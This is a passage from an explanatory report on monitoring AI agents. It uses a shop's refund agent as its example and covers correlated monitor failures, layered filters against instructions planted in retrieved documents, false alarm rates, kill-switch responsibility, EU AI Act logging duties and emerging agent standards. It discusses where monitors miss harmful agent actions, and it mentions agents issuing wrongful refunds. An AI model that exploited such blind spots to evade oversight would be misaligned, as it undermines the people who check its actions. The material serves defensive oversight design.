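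No one seems to have published a measurement of c for a provider's monitor, a proxy and a monitor inside the deployer's system watching the same agents. The closest evidence is in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), which tested twelve small language-model monitors on simulated payments. Each monitor read one of three records: an invoice, the company's own file on the supplier, or the supplier's website. When several monitors wrongly approved the same fraud, they had usually read the same record. A rule requiring approvals based on at least two different records blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4 percent and was no safer.

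This suggests that the shop will gain more from monitors that use different evidence than from several models reading the same ticket. The payment company's refund history, for example, doesn't depend on what the customer wrote. Zanolini also found cases in which no rule for combining the twelve monitors would have been reliable. Adding an ordinary program that compared the payment's details with the company's file solved the problem in the cases tested. A proxy with fixed rules can do that kind of check.

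Darapaneni and colleagues use assumed figures to show how a layer can add little protection. In their example, 80 percent of instructions planted in retrieved documents get past the model. Adding a filter on the user's message lowers this only to 76 percent, because the filter never reads the documents. Adding a filter on the model's answers lowers it to 42 percent, and also having a separate model without permissions read the documents lowers it to 4.2 percent. These figures come from multiplying the layers' miss rates, which they warn gives the wrong answer when the layers use related models or have trouble with the same languages. If the shop's proxy used the agent's own model to judge refunds, the proxy and the agent might misread the same complaint.

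False alarms also add up. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are bad, and each monitor independently flags 1 percent of the harmless sessions by mistake.

| Rule for raising an alert | Bad sessions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 8 | About 100 |
| Either monitor | 9.4 | About 199 |
| Both monitors | 5.6 | About 1 |

The shop could hold a refund if either monitor flags it and stop the agent altogether only if both do. This works much less well if the monitors raise the same false alarms. Suppose a provider's signal also flagged 80 percent of the 21 real cases among the 610 sessions that Snowflake reviewed. If it flagged 1 percent of the other sessions, the reviewers would have a list of about 17 real cases and 6 false ones. If it flagged 40 percent of them, because security work triggers both detectors, the list would have about 236 false cases alongside the same 17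 real ones.

A deployer can estimate c by running 100 known failures through a test copy of its system and recording which monitor catches each one. The first monitor would miss about 20. If the second caught 14 of those, the best estimate of c would be 70 percent, but the true value could plausibly be from 48 to 85 percent. Estimating overlap accurately therefore takes many more test cases than estimating either monitor's catch rate.

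### Who reads the alert and who can stop the agent

In these designs, the deployer does most of the work. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI leaves customers to investigate alerts themselves. It also warns developers that its misalignment monitoring can miss problems, and tells them to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. A shop following this advice would have its own safeguards against bad refunds rather than rely on the provider to catch them.

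Several parties can stop some part of the agent's work. The provider can stop the model from responding, and the proxy can refuse the agent's remaining calls. The payment company may be able to suspend the shop's account. The shop can do the most, if it has prepared. Podala Narasimha recommends a single rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its programs, cuts off its network access and ends its sessions at the gateway. Without rehearsal, staff may discover during an incident that they have stopped the harness but left its credentials working.

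The danger is that each party assumes another is watching. Anthropic and Irregular made a mistake of this kind when a misunderstanding between them left test machines connected to the internet. The shop can reduce the risk by writing down, for each source of alerts:

- who reads them, and who takes over when that person is away
- what that person may stop without asking anyone
- how soon the proxy should start holding refunds if nobody responds
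- which outside companies the shop has to call, and which have to call the shop.

The customer deals only with the shop, so the shop will usually have to correct a wrong refund whichever monitor missed it. The shop's contracts with the provider and the proxy's operator will largely determine whether it can recover the loss from either of them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes some of these duties law, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk. The Act uses "provider" for whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under their own name, so a company that builds its own hiring agent on a rented model could be both the provider and the deployer.

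- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help identify risks and let people monitor how the system operates.
- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep those logs, to the extent that they are under its control, for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
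- **Article 26** gives deployers the same duty for logs under their control. They must also monitor the system and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think that using the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

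If a deployer rents its proxy and only the vendor can open the logs, it isn't obvious that the deployer has them "under their control", so the contract should give the deployer access and a way to export them. The Act also doesn't require a shared trace identifier, so a provider and a deployer could each keep their logs for six months and still be unable to match them.

Logs often contain personal data, which organisations shouldn't keep without a reason under European privacy law. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest keeping the structure of each record, such as which documents the system retrieved and who approved the action, for the full legal period. The operator would keep the text itself for less time, and would store it only if someone had to review the request, the system refused it, or the output became part of a lasting record.

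### Standards still in progress

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). The same month, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. In its call for comments, which closed on April 2, NIST (2026) also asked about auditing and non-repudiation, which means keeping evidence that stops a party from later denying what its agent did.

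NIST received more than 600 formal responses and is planning a demonstration project, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Biometric Update (2026) reports that the final product will be a practice guide with example systems built from commercial technology. The guide could help the shop and its payment company recognise the same agent, but it can't require either of them to keep a log or read an alert.

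MCP's maintainers made agent identity one of five priorities in their August roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP's current authorisation is designed for a person to approve access in a browser, which doesn't suit an agent that runs in the cloud while its user is away or passes part of a task to another agent. The maintainers plan to define a standard way for servers to recognise such agents, based on existing login standards.

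Their work on monitoring is less advanced. An earlier Model Context Protocol (MCP) roadmap listed audit trails and gateway behaviour among the problems that companies run into, but described this group of problems as the least defined of its four priorities. The August announcement mentions neither audit trails nor gateways. A separate proposal would standardise interceptors, which are programs that check, change or record MCP messages at agreed points, so that a deployer could write one check and use it with many servers. A working group whose scope includes audit logging and gateways is developing the proposal, but WorkOS reported in July that it was still a draft with no timetable.

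Podala Narasimha lists other gaps that affect joined records. There is no common format for asking a policy engine whether to allow a tool call, and no standard way to carry a user's identity through a chain of agents. Until these standards exist, a company that joins records across several vendors will have to write and maintain much of the connecting code itself.

### What each operator gains and loses

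An organisation that runs a monitor deals with delays and false alarms every day, but the monitor helps only when something goes wrong. Operators differ in how much these disruptions affect them and how much they benefit from the monitor.

The deployer loses money when a bad refund goes through, so it has a direct reason to monitor well. But the managers who want refunds to go out quickly may also set the limits. After a week of false alarms, they could easily clear the queue by raising the limit from $100 to $500. Giving the fraud team control of the limit would make this harder.

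**A cloud platform** that runs a gateway for many customers can afford specialist staff, but it usually earns more when customers run more agents. Snowflake also sells access to OpenAI's models while offering a gateway that monitors agents using them. eWeek's *Snowflake and OpenAI Unveil $200M AI Partnership* (2026) reports a deal that makes the models available directly to Snowflake's 12,600 customers, and Snowflake says the two companies will sell together. This is not evidence that Snowflake would play down a fault in an OpenAI model, but a customer could reasonably ask whether its detector treats every company's models alike.

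**An independent firm** has less reason to favour one model. But it depends on the companies it monitors to renew their contracts, and if it sells detection, it benefits when the threat looks large. Stein and colleagues warn that monitoring paid for by industry can be poor without the right incentives, and that independent monitors need funding and access. An independent proxy company can read the calls its customers send through it but can't demand the provider's transcripts or the payment company's records.

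A model provider that also sells a gateway could join records most easily, because it would have both the model's output and the tool calls. It could also use what it learned to correct the model. But the gateway would not be an independent check on the provider. If the log recorded the provider's model issuing wrongful refunds, the provider would have a commercial reason to understate the problem. It might also learn a lot about its rivals if customers used the gateway with other companies' models.

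With any outside operator, the shop can protect itself by keeping its own copy of the proxy's log. It can also send harmless test violations through the proxy at irregular intervals, without warning the operator, and record how long someone takes to call.
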